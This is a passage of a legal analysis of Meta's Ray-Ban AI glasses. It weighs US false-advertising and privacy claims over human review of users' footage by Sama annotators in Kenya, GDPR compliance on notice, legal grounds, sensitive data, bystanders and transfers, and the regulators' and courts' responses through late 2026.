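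A third case, *Whiteside v. Kimberly-Clark* (2024), concerned baby wipes labelled "plant-based". The court let the claim proceed for packets that said this without qualification. It rejected the claim for packets where an asterisk and a short note, both on the front, explained that the wipes were at least 70% plant-based by weight.

Meta's best argument follows the shampoo case, treating "Designed for privacy" like the name "Nature Fusion" and the policies like the back of the bottle. The slogan could refer to the recording light, the gallery that stays on the phone, or the settings, all of which exist. Meta could go further and call it puffery, the legal term for praise so vague that nobody relies on it as fact. It could add that anyone buying an AI assistant knows it relies on a company's servers to answer questions, and that a buyer who wanted to know more could have looked at the policies.

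The plaintiffs can answer that "controlled by you" is much less vague. It describes who makes the decisions about the glasses, and Meta made the decisions about human review of pictures. The phrase also invites a literal reading because Meta advertised control after taking away two controls from American owners in April 2025: their choice about storing voice recordings and their separate switch for camera use.

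Even if a judge found the slogan ambiguous, the comparison with the shampoo bottle is imperfect because the back of that bottle answered the customer's question. Meta's Supplemental Policy did not answer a buyer's question about pictures, so the buyer also had to read the Meta AI Terms. A fairer comparison would be an ingredients list split between the bottle and a general leaflet about all of the manufacturer's products.

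Meta is in a stronger position on voice recordings, because the same policy does mention reviewers. A judge could reasonably treat the two kinds of data differently.

Timing also counts against Meta. Buyers see the advertising before they pay, but they usually see the terms only afterwards, when they pair the glasses with the app. Accepting the terms may still matter for the users' claims, which depend on whether they consented to what Meta later did with their data, but it is weaker evidence that the advertising was fair when they bought the glasses.

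The plaintiffs' claims about pictures therefore have a good chance of surviving a motion by Meta to dismiss them, particularly the claims based on "controlled by you". Surviving would mean only that the plaintiffs had described a plausible deception. To win at trial, they would need evidence of how buyers understood the words, which lawyers often gather through consumer surveys. A survey might find that most people thought the slogan referred to the recording light.

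Meta could have put an asterisk beside "controlled by you" and explained below it that people may review what owners send to Meta AI. Like the line on the baby wipes, that explanation would have greatly weakened the plaintiffs' case. The plaintiffs say they noticed no such qualification.

### Did Meta have to mention reviewers in its advertising?

The lawyers also argue that, regardless of any slogan, Meta misled buyers by not mentioning human review in its advertising.

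American companies don't have to advertise every unwelcome fact about a product. In *Hodsdon v. Mars* (2018), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that a chocolate maker should have disclosed on its wrappers that there was child labour in its supply chain, because the labour did not affect how the chocolate functioned or make it dangerous to eat. Under California law, omitting a fact is more likely to count as deception if the fact concerns the product's central function or a safety hazard, or if it contradicts something the company said.

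The Clarkson lawyers clearly wrote their complaint with these rules in mind. On central function, they argue that a buyer who won't accept review is left with sunglasses that cost $299 to $799 and have no smart features. This is an exaggeration, because the glasses still take photos and play music with Meta AI off. But the assistant is the reason the product has "AI" in its name, and a blind customer may have bought the glasses only for that feature.

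On safety, the lawyers warn that people who get hold of the footage could use it for blackmail, stalking, identity theft and even kidnapping. Annotators did see bank cards and faces, so the warning has some basis. But the lawyers support it mainly with leaks at other companies' suppliers, and they do not identify anyone whom a reviewer of Meta's footage has robbed or blackmailed. A judge could find the danger too remote to count as a hazard of the product.

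Their best route is probably to argue that the omission contradicted what Meta did say. Mars had not advertised its chocolate as free of child labour, whereas Meta did advertise privacy and control. Once Meta had raised the subject, leaving out the reviewers gave buyers incomplete information. This argument depends on the slogans, so the second claim is less independent of the first than it looks.

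### Who saw the slogans, and what did they lose?

Bartone bought her glasses on Meta's website and Canu bought his in a shop, and both say they relied heavily on the privacy promises. The companies will probably ask which advertisements each of them saw and when, since somebody who bought the glasses in 2023 can't have relied on a page that Meta wrote later.

This is a bigger problem when a few buyers want to represent millions. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the Ninth Circuit threw out a nationwide class of car buyers, partly because many of them had probably never seen the disputed advertising and partly because consumer law differs from state to state. The Clarkson lawyers seem to have prepared for both objections. They call Meta's campaign "pervasive", which would make it likely that most buyers saw some of it, and they propose separate classes of buyers for 16 states in case the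 national one fails.

The loss they claim is a price premium, the extra amount people paid because they believed the privacy claims. They cite surveys to show that privacy matters to buyers. One figure they use is that 94% of American iPhone users refused to let companies track them when Apple began to ask. This is good evidence that people say no when given a simple choice, but poor evidence of what they would pay for privacy, because refusing cost iPhone users nothing. Meta did not give buyers such a choice about human review.

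The lawyers also say that Meta's promises led to record sales, noting that sales in 2025 were three times those of 2024. New models and better software could explain much of that growth. Economists can try to measure any premium buyers paid because of the promises by asking people to choose between imaginary products at different prices. The result may be a few dollars a pair, but that could still add up to a large sum. Clarkson Law Firm's *Meta AI Glasses Class Action Lawsuit Filed* puts sales at about seven million pairs, and a $10 premium on even one million of them would come to $10 million.

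Meta's new switch for visual data makes "controlled by you" more accurate for anyone who has bought the glasses since late September 2026. It reduces the need for an injunction, but it can't change what Meta told earlier buyers or what they paid.

### Why the bystanders' claims are different

Advertising law offers little to bystanders in view of the glasses. They bought nothing, so they paid no premium, and most had no reason to look at Meta's privacy page. "Built for your privacy and others' too" was a promise about them, but Meta made it to its customers. Bystanders' claims have to rest on privacy and recording laws.

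Meta's most useful defence is that wearers accepted its terms, but that defence does not work for bystanders, such as a woman on a train, who never accepted them. The plaintiffs argue that a bystander has not accepted the terms even if she agreed to be recorded.

Brian Hall, the privacy lawyer Gioino interviewed, thought bystanders were the people most at risk, but said that American privacy laws "are not designed to protect those people". He saw the laws as written for the person who uses a device and manages its data. A bystander would also struggle to show that a picture of them reached Meta, because they would have to know who was wearing the glasses and whether that person was using the assistant or just taking a photo for the gallery.

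Barnes & Thornburg ask whose privacy a company means when it sells a product as "designed for privacy". Meta's slogan refers to the wearer's privacy, because the "you" in its second half, "controlled by you", is the wearer.

### The senators and the Federal Trade Commission

Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, opened an inquiry on 29 October 2026. In their letter to Zuckerberg, they call the glasses "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" (quoted in Yildirim, 2026, *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*). They allege that Meta had identified risks to bystanders before the first launch in 2021 and sold the product anyway.

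The senators asked whether Meta had tested the glasses for safety and examined their effect on human rights before release, how it had weighed the privacy risks, and what safeguards it has now. They gave Meta until 25 November to answer (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks from AI camera*). The letter has no legal force of its own, but a full answer could help the plaintiffs. If it included a document showing that Meta had foreseen the problem, Meta would find it harder to defend the slogans as an honest simplification.

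The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, has more power and has repeatedly acted against the company. Clarkson Law Firm's March complaint recounts that the commission accused Facebook of misleading people about how much control they had over their personal information. Facebook settled in 2012 and accepted an order that forbids it to misrepresent its privacy practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over breaches of that order, and in 2023 the commission proposed tightening the terms again.

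The commission's 1983 policy on deception is also stricter about fine print than the shampoo ruling. Under that policy, accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If the commission decided that "controlled by you" misrepresented how Meta handles pictures, it could seek penalties under the existing order without proving that any buyer had overpaid.

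## Did the disclosure meet European and British data protection law?

Meta probably did not tell Europeans clearly enough that people might look at pictures from their glasses, although its notice about voice recordings was much better. As of early December 2026, no regulator or court is known to have ruled on human review of the footage. Hamburg's data protection authority came closest in September, when it concluded that Meta usually has no legal ground for training AI on recordings of bystanders.

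The main law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identifiable person, such as a photo of a face or of a letter with a name on it. Britain kept nearly the same rules, with the same article numbers, when it left the EU. Most duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. When Meta had Sama label pictures, Meta was almost certainly the controller and Sama its processor.

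### Did Meta give clear information?

Under Article 5, companies must handle personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. Article 12 requires them to explain what they do in a form that is "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible". Article 13 lists what the explanation must contain, including the purpose and legal ground of each use, who receives the data, whether it leaves the EU, and how long the company keeps it.

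Human review is not on that list, but according to the regulation's preamble, people should know that their data are "collected, used, consulted or otherwise processed", and to what extent. An annotator who opens a picture of someone's bedroom is clearly consulting that person's data, so Meta would have a weak argument if it claimed that it had no specific duty to mention human review.

Companies may spread the information over several documents, and Meta did mention manual review in its general policy and the Meta AI Terms. But the European section on the glasses mentioned reviewers only in connection with voice recordings that wearers had agreed to store. Someone who looked there, the obvious place, would have been misled about pictures, so it is hard to call the information easily accessible.

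The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said that companies must tell people clearly what data they collect and how they use it, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The ICO was describing the law and did not judge Meta's compliance. The firm thinks regulators are unlikely to accept disclosures of human review buried in long terms of service.

Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the Vienna-based campaign group noyb, told the Swedish newspapers that wearers may not realise the camera is recording when they talk to the assistant, according to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*. She took the intimate content of the footage as a strong sign of this. It is some evidence, but wearers who knew how the camera worked could also have forgotten that it was on.

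Article 13 lets a company name "categories of recipients" instead of individual firms, which helps Meta. "Vendors and service providers" is a category, though a vague one. But in guidance from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities expect companies to name recipients or describe their work and location, and generally to name the countries outside the EU where the data goes. A court doesn't have to follow that guidance. Still, leaving out Kenya seems harder to defend than leaving out Sama, because Article 13 has no option of listing countries by category.

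In January 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the Austrian postal service that people who request their data are normally entitled to know exactly who received it. A Swedish owner could therefore ask Meta whether it had shown their pictures to Sama. Meta did not answer the newspapers' question about Swedish clips, but its reply to such a request would answer it at least for that owner.

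Meta's documents about the glasses also did not state how long it stores pictures. Article 13 allows a company to give the criteria for deciding the storage period instead. Meta said elsewhere that it decides case by case, but that would not help a wearer work out whether a picture still exists.

### Did Meta have a legal ground for using the pictures?

Consent is only one of six grounds for processing personal data under Article 6 of the GDPR, so Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches* is too strict when it describes EU law as requiring consent before a company collects such data. When a wearer asks what kind of plant they are looking at, Meta needs the picture to answer and can rely on its contract with the wearer. Labelling the picture afterwards to improve the assistant is a different purpose, which needs its own ground.

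Meta relies on "legitimate interests" for that purpose in its British policy of October 2026. To use this ground, the company must have a genuine interest and need the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest.

Meta has a genuine interest in improving its assistant, but the other conditions are harder to meet when a stranger looks at the picture. Meta would have to explain why pictures from volunteers would not have been enough, and the opt-out it introduced in September 2026 suggests that it did not need everyone's. Poor notice also weakens Meta's legal basis, because the weighing of interests depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. Meta told wearers so little about human review of pictures that it can't easily claim they expected it.

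Meta's position was worse in the EU than in Britain. Meta did not list pictures in its March 2026 policy for the European Economic Area among the glasses data it used on the basis of legitimate interests. If annotators were labelling Europeans' pictures at that time, Meta had not told wearers there what its legal basis was.

Sardeli told the Swedish newspapers that the practice had no legal ground if it took place in Europe. She thought Meta should need explicit consent to train AI, because users in practice lose control of material once it goes into a model.

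Courts and regulators have not required explicit consent for AI training in general. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users, finding that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, had accepted in 2024 that this ground can cover AI models in some cases. For an ordinary picture of a plant, Sardeli's demand for explicit consent is a possible reading of the law but not an established rule.

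The Cologne ruling helps Meta less with the glasses. The Hamburg authority distinguished the two situations in its September report, according to PPC Land (2026), an advertising industry news site. The Cologne case concerned registered users who had made their posts public, after an information campaign and with a way to opt out. None of this applies to bystanders in front of the glasses. Wearers are in between, since they have an account and can object through Meta's form, but never made the pictures of their homes public. A court would have to decide whether the form was enough.

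PPC Land writes in its account of the Hamburg report that Meta has trained on European users' interactions since spring 2025 unless they object. The later date in Sunglass Hut's staff sheet is therefore probably a mistake.

Pictures taken by accident are harder to justify, because the wearer did not ask for a service and Meta can't claim it was providing one. The Hamburg investigators found that accidental activations were rare on the 2023 model they tested. The wake phrase worked almost only when the wearer spoke it, and the few false activations came from similar words such as "metamorphosis". These were laboratory tests, but they count against the idea that accidental activations produced much of the footage reviewed in Nairobi.

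Meta gave Europeans a choice about voice recordings but named legitimate interests, not consent, as its legal ground. When a company relies on consent, Article 7 of the GDPR requires it to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. The investigators found the switch for voice recordings several menus deep, under device settings, while the app's "Data & Privacy" section offered only an export of the user's data. Turning the switch off did not delete earlier recordings. Deleting the chat history left the same questions in the voice activity log, so a user had to clear both.

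On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a position in the Council on reforming the GDPR that would make AI training easier to justify by explicitly recognising legitimate interests as a ground for it (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*). The Council dropped the European Commission's proposal for an unconditional right to object to such training and kept the existing right, which a company can sometimes override. Sardeli said the change would reduce users' control over their data. The reform is not yet law, and Meta's conduct in 2025 and early 2026 falls under the present rules.

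### Was some of the footage too sensitive to use?

Article 9 gives extra protection to data such as that about health, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. A company may use such data only if an exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. For a commercial product, the obvious exception is explicit consent.

Clips of people having sex clearly concern their sex life. The status of a picture of someone undressing is less certain, because Article 9 does not list nudity. A bank card falls outside the article. A photo of a medicine bottle could reveal an illness.

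Meta can answer that it never wanted such footage, and former employees said it was not supposed to train on sensitive data. But in a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at that point, the ban applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. No court has applied this rule to a camera that films whatever its wearer looks at. On a strict reading, Meta would have needed either explicit consent or a filter that removed intimate scenes before it used the footage to improve its products.

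Sardeli's argument is strongest here. But even if the wearer gave explicit consent, a clip of two people in bed would also require the other person's consent.

A face counts as specially protected biometric data under Article 9 only when a company processes it to identify someone, so an annotator looking at an unblurred face does not trigger that protection. The Hamburg investigators found that Meta's app had database tables for grouping faces, but the tables were empty, and the tests did not show that the glasses were identifying people.

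### What did Meta owe bystanders?

Because bystanders never accepted Meta's terms, Meta can't rely on a contract with them. They still have the same rights over their data as the wearer, including the right to information.

The GDPR does not apply to private individuals who handle data for purely personal purposes. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses*, adopted on 13 October 2026, says this exemption covers a wearer who shares a video with a relative or friend, but not companies that supply the means to do so. A company that analyses a camera image to answer a wearer's question may itself be a controller of the data of other people in the picture. It should not rely on wearers to inform those people.

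On the EDPB's reading, Meta has its own duty to inform, even though wearers may well have a duty to ask for consent, as the staff sheet at Sunglass Hut tells them.

PPC Land reports that the Court of Justice ruled in 2025, in a case about body cameras worn for a Swedish transport operator, that people must learn the essential facts, such as who is filming and why, at the moment of recording. A privacy policy on Meta's website can't give a passer-by those facts in time, so in practice Meta depends on the light on the frame.

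The Hamburg investigators found the light practically invisible outdoors or in sunlight. On the 2023 model, it glowed only dimly when the wearer used the assistant. On the newer Gen 2 glasses, it did not come on at all when the wearer asked Meta AI about the surroundings. This contradicts Meta's statement to the press in March that the light always comes on when the camera takes images. It also means that there was the weakest warning, or none, for the pictures most likely to reach a reviewer.

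A visible light may not be enough either. Soares cites a study by HateAid, a German organisation against digital violence, in which 61% of adults did not recognise the light as a sign of recording. HateAid is campaigning against the glasses, but the result fits the doubts that Ireland's regulator had expressed about field testing. The EDPB reports that its chair, Anu Talus, suggested bright lights and audio signals. Swierczynski writes in *Meta glasses’ privacy protections neglect those being watched* that Meta has called protections such as an audible shutter sound "simply not practical".

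The Hamburg authority went further than the EDPB on the wearer's position. In its view, a wearer who leaves AI training switched on can no longer claim to be using the glasses privately, because the data goes to a company for its own purposes. That would make the wearer and Meta joint controllers of the bystander's data, and both would need a legal ground for processing it. The authority did not think consent would work, since bystanders don't know what is happening. Nor did it think legitimate interests would outweigh the rights of people who have no dealings with Meta and no real chance to object beforehand. It made a cautious exception for visually impaired wearers who use the glasses to find their way or identify objects, because their need could outweigh a bystander's interest.

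If the authority is right, Meta's unclear notices put its customers at legal risk. To inform a bystander properly, a wearer would have to explain that Meta may train its AI on the picture. Many wearers could not have explained this, let alone that a contractor might look at the picture.

The authority's conclusions are about AI training and do not settle the law on human review. But labelling pictures is a step in training, and it involves a stranger looking at bystanders as well as a computer processing their images. The review therefore seems at least as hard for Meta to justify as the training.

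### The contract with Sama

Under Article 28, a controller needs a written contract with each processor. The processor must follow the controller's instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, keep the data secure and allow audits. When the work ends, it must delete the data or give it back.

The contract between Meta and Sama is not public, so outsiders can't check these terms. The Decoder reports that the annotators signed extensive non-disclosure agreements. Workers found them oppressive, but Article 28 requires this kind of confidentiality commitment. The GDPR did not require Meta to answer the newspapers about its audits, but a regulator could demand the contract and the audit records.

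Sama's liquidation makes the duty to delete or return data more pressing. If the annotators worked entirely on Meta's software, as one of them said, Sama may have held little footage of its own, but someone would have to check.

### Could Meta send footage to Kenya?

Articles 44 to 46 of the GDPR allow a company to send personal data outside the EU only if the data stays protected. The simplest legal basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects data about as well as the EU does. Kenya had no such decision when the newspapers published. The EU and Kenya began talks in May 2024, according to The Decoder, and were still negotiating in March 2026, according to Digital Watch. There is no sign of a decision since then, and a later one would not cover transfers Meta had already made.

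Even without a decision, Meta could have transferred the data legally by using another safeguard, most obviously the standard clauses the Commission has written for contracts with companies abroad. It would also have had to check that Kenyan law allowed Sama to comply with them. The rules apply even if the files never left a European data centre, because the EU's authorities also count it as a transfer when a company abroad views data remotely. Storing the data on the servers in Sweden and Denmark that the newspapers traced would therefore not have exempted Meta.

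Petra Wierup, a lawyer at the Swedish data protection authority IMY, told the newspapers that if Meta is the controller, the protection must extend to subcontractors outside the EU and be no weaker there. Meta says in its privacy policy that it moves data around the world because it is "a company that operates globally", but that reason does not explain how Meta protects the data.

The law therefore required Meta to have a safeguard for any European footage that annotators saw in Nairobi. Only Meta, Sama and perhaps some regulators have seen the documents that would show whether Meta had one and whether it was good enough.

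### What have the authorities done?

Most authorities have asked questions or given general advice. The table separates those steps from investigations and findings.

| Who acted | Step | Date | Type of step | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's Garante | Asked Meta how the glasses collect personal data | Before the Swedish report | Letter | No finding on human review |
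| Sweden's IMY | A lawyer explained the rules to the newspapers | February 2026 | Comment | No known investigation |
| 35 members of the European Parliament | Asked the Commission about consent and transfers | 4 March 2026 | Parliamentary question | The Commission's answer is unclear |
| UK's ICO | Asked Meta for information | March 2026 | Letter | No known finding |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Asked Meta for information | March 2026 | Letter | No known finding |
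| Kenya's data commissioner | Investigated privacy and AI training | Confirmed 31 March 2026 | Inquiry | Findings promised, none known |
| France's CNIL | Warned about smart glasses and launched an action plan | 29 June 2026 | General warning | No known finding against Meta |
| Hamburg's data protection authority | Published a technical and legal report | 10 September 2026 | Findings, but no order to Meta | Meta usually lacks a legal ground for training on bystanders' data |
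| EDPB | Adopted a statement on smart glasses | 13 October 2026 | Non-binding guidance | Makers can't pass their duties to wearers |
| Dutch data protection authority | Advised against buying camera glasses with AI for general use | 19 November 2026 | Consumer advice | No known order to Meta |

Ireland's regulator normally leads cross-border EU cases involving Meta because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. Both the Irish regulator and the ICO had written to Meta by 5 March, according to Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026), in *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny after report on AI glasses*. Meta's replies are not public. The ICO withheld its correspondence with Meta about smart glasses when someone requested it, according to *IC-487988-F4L7* (2026), an entry in the ICO's disclosure log dated 30 March.

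Five Swedish Social Democrats and 30 other members of the European Parliament, from several political groups, asked what the Commission would do to make Meta comply, and wanted it to study the privacy risks of any change to the GDPR (Dibrani, Fritzon and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy risks and GDPR compliance issues linked to Meta’s smart glasses*). On 4 June, members of the liberal Renew group asked what else the EU could do and called for guidance on how existing rules apply to the glasses (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026). Around the start of December, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen acknowledged the need for safeguards but was confident in the existing rules, according to Soares. Five countries, including France and Germany, had called for a common EU position.

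Kenya opened the only known formal investigation by a data protection authority that followed directly from the scandal. Tongola's *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses* (2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a campaign group, petitioned the data commissioner on 6 March. The petition raised concerns about Kenyans being secretly filmed and about the possible use of their data to train Meta's AI. More than 150 organisations and individuals later supported it. Mwakilishi's *Kenya Opens Probe Into Meta AI Glasses Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that the commissioner said it had opened the investigation on its own initiative. The investigation covers how Meta collects and processes personal data, especially for AI training, which could include the work in Nairobi.

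South Africa's Information Regulator met Meta about the glasses in September and says no single law there covers such devices, according to *Meta met Information Regulator over its camera glasses* (van Rooyen, 2026).

The Hamburg report contains the most detailed findings. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) summarises the authority's view that wearers are generally not allowed to record people beyond their close family and friends. The report is not a ruling, however, and Meta could challenge its reasoning if an authority tried to enforce it.

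Courts may decide some of these issues sooner. On 24 November, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued EssilorLuxottica in Berlin. It argues that buyers did not learn that using the glasses could breach the GDPR, according to Geo News' *Meta, Ray-Ban face lawsuit in Germany over smart glasses* (2026). The federation also planned to take Meta to court, and Soares writes that it has begun proceedings over misleading advertising. Its complaint concerns what buyers may lawfully do with the glasses, so a judge might never consider the annotators' work.

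The Dutch case is closer to the subject of the Swedish report. On 26 November, the consumer organisation Consumentenbond, the online safety group Offlimits and others asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of the glasses, require changes to pairs already sold, and bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares expects a ruling by 24 December. A ban on training would remove the main reason for showing such recordings to annotators, though Meta might still want people to review them for safety or to find faults.
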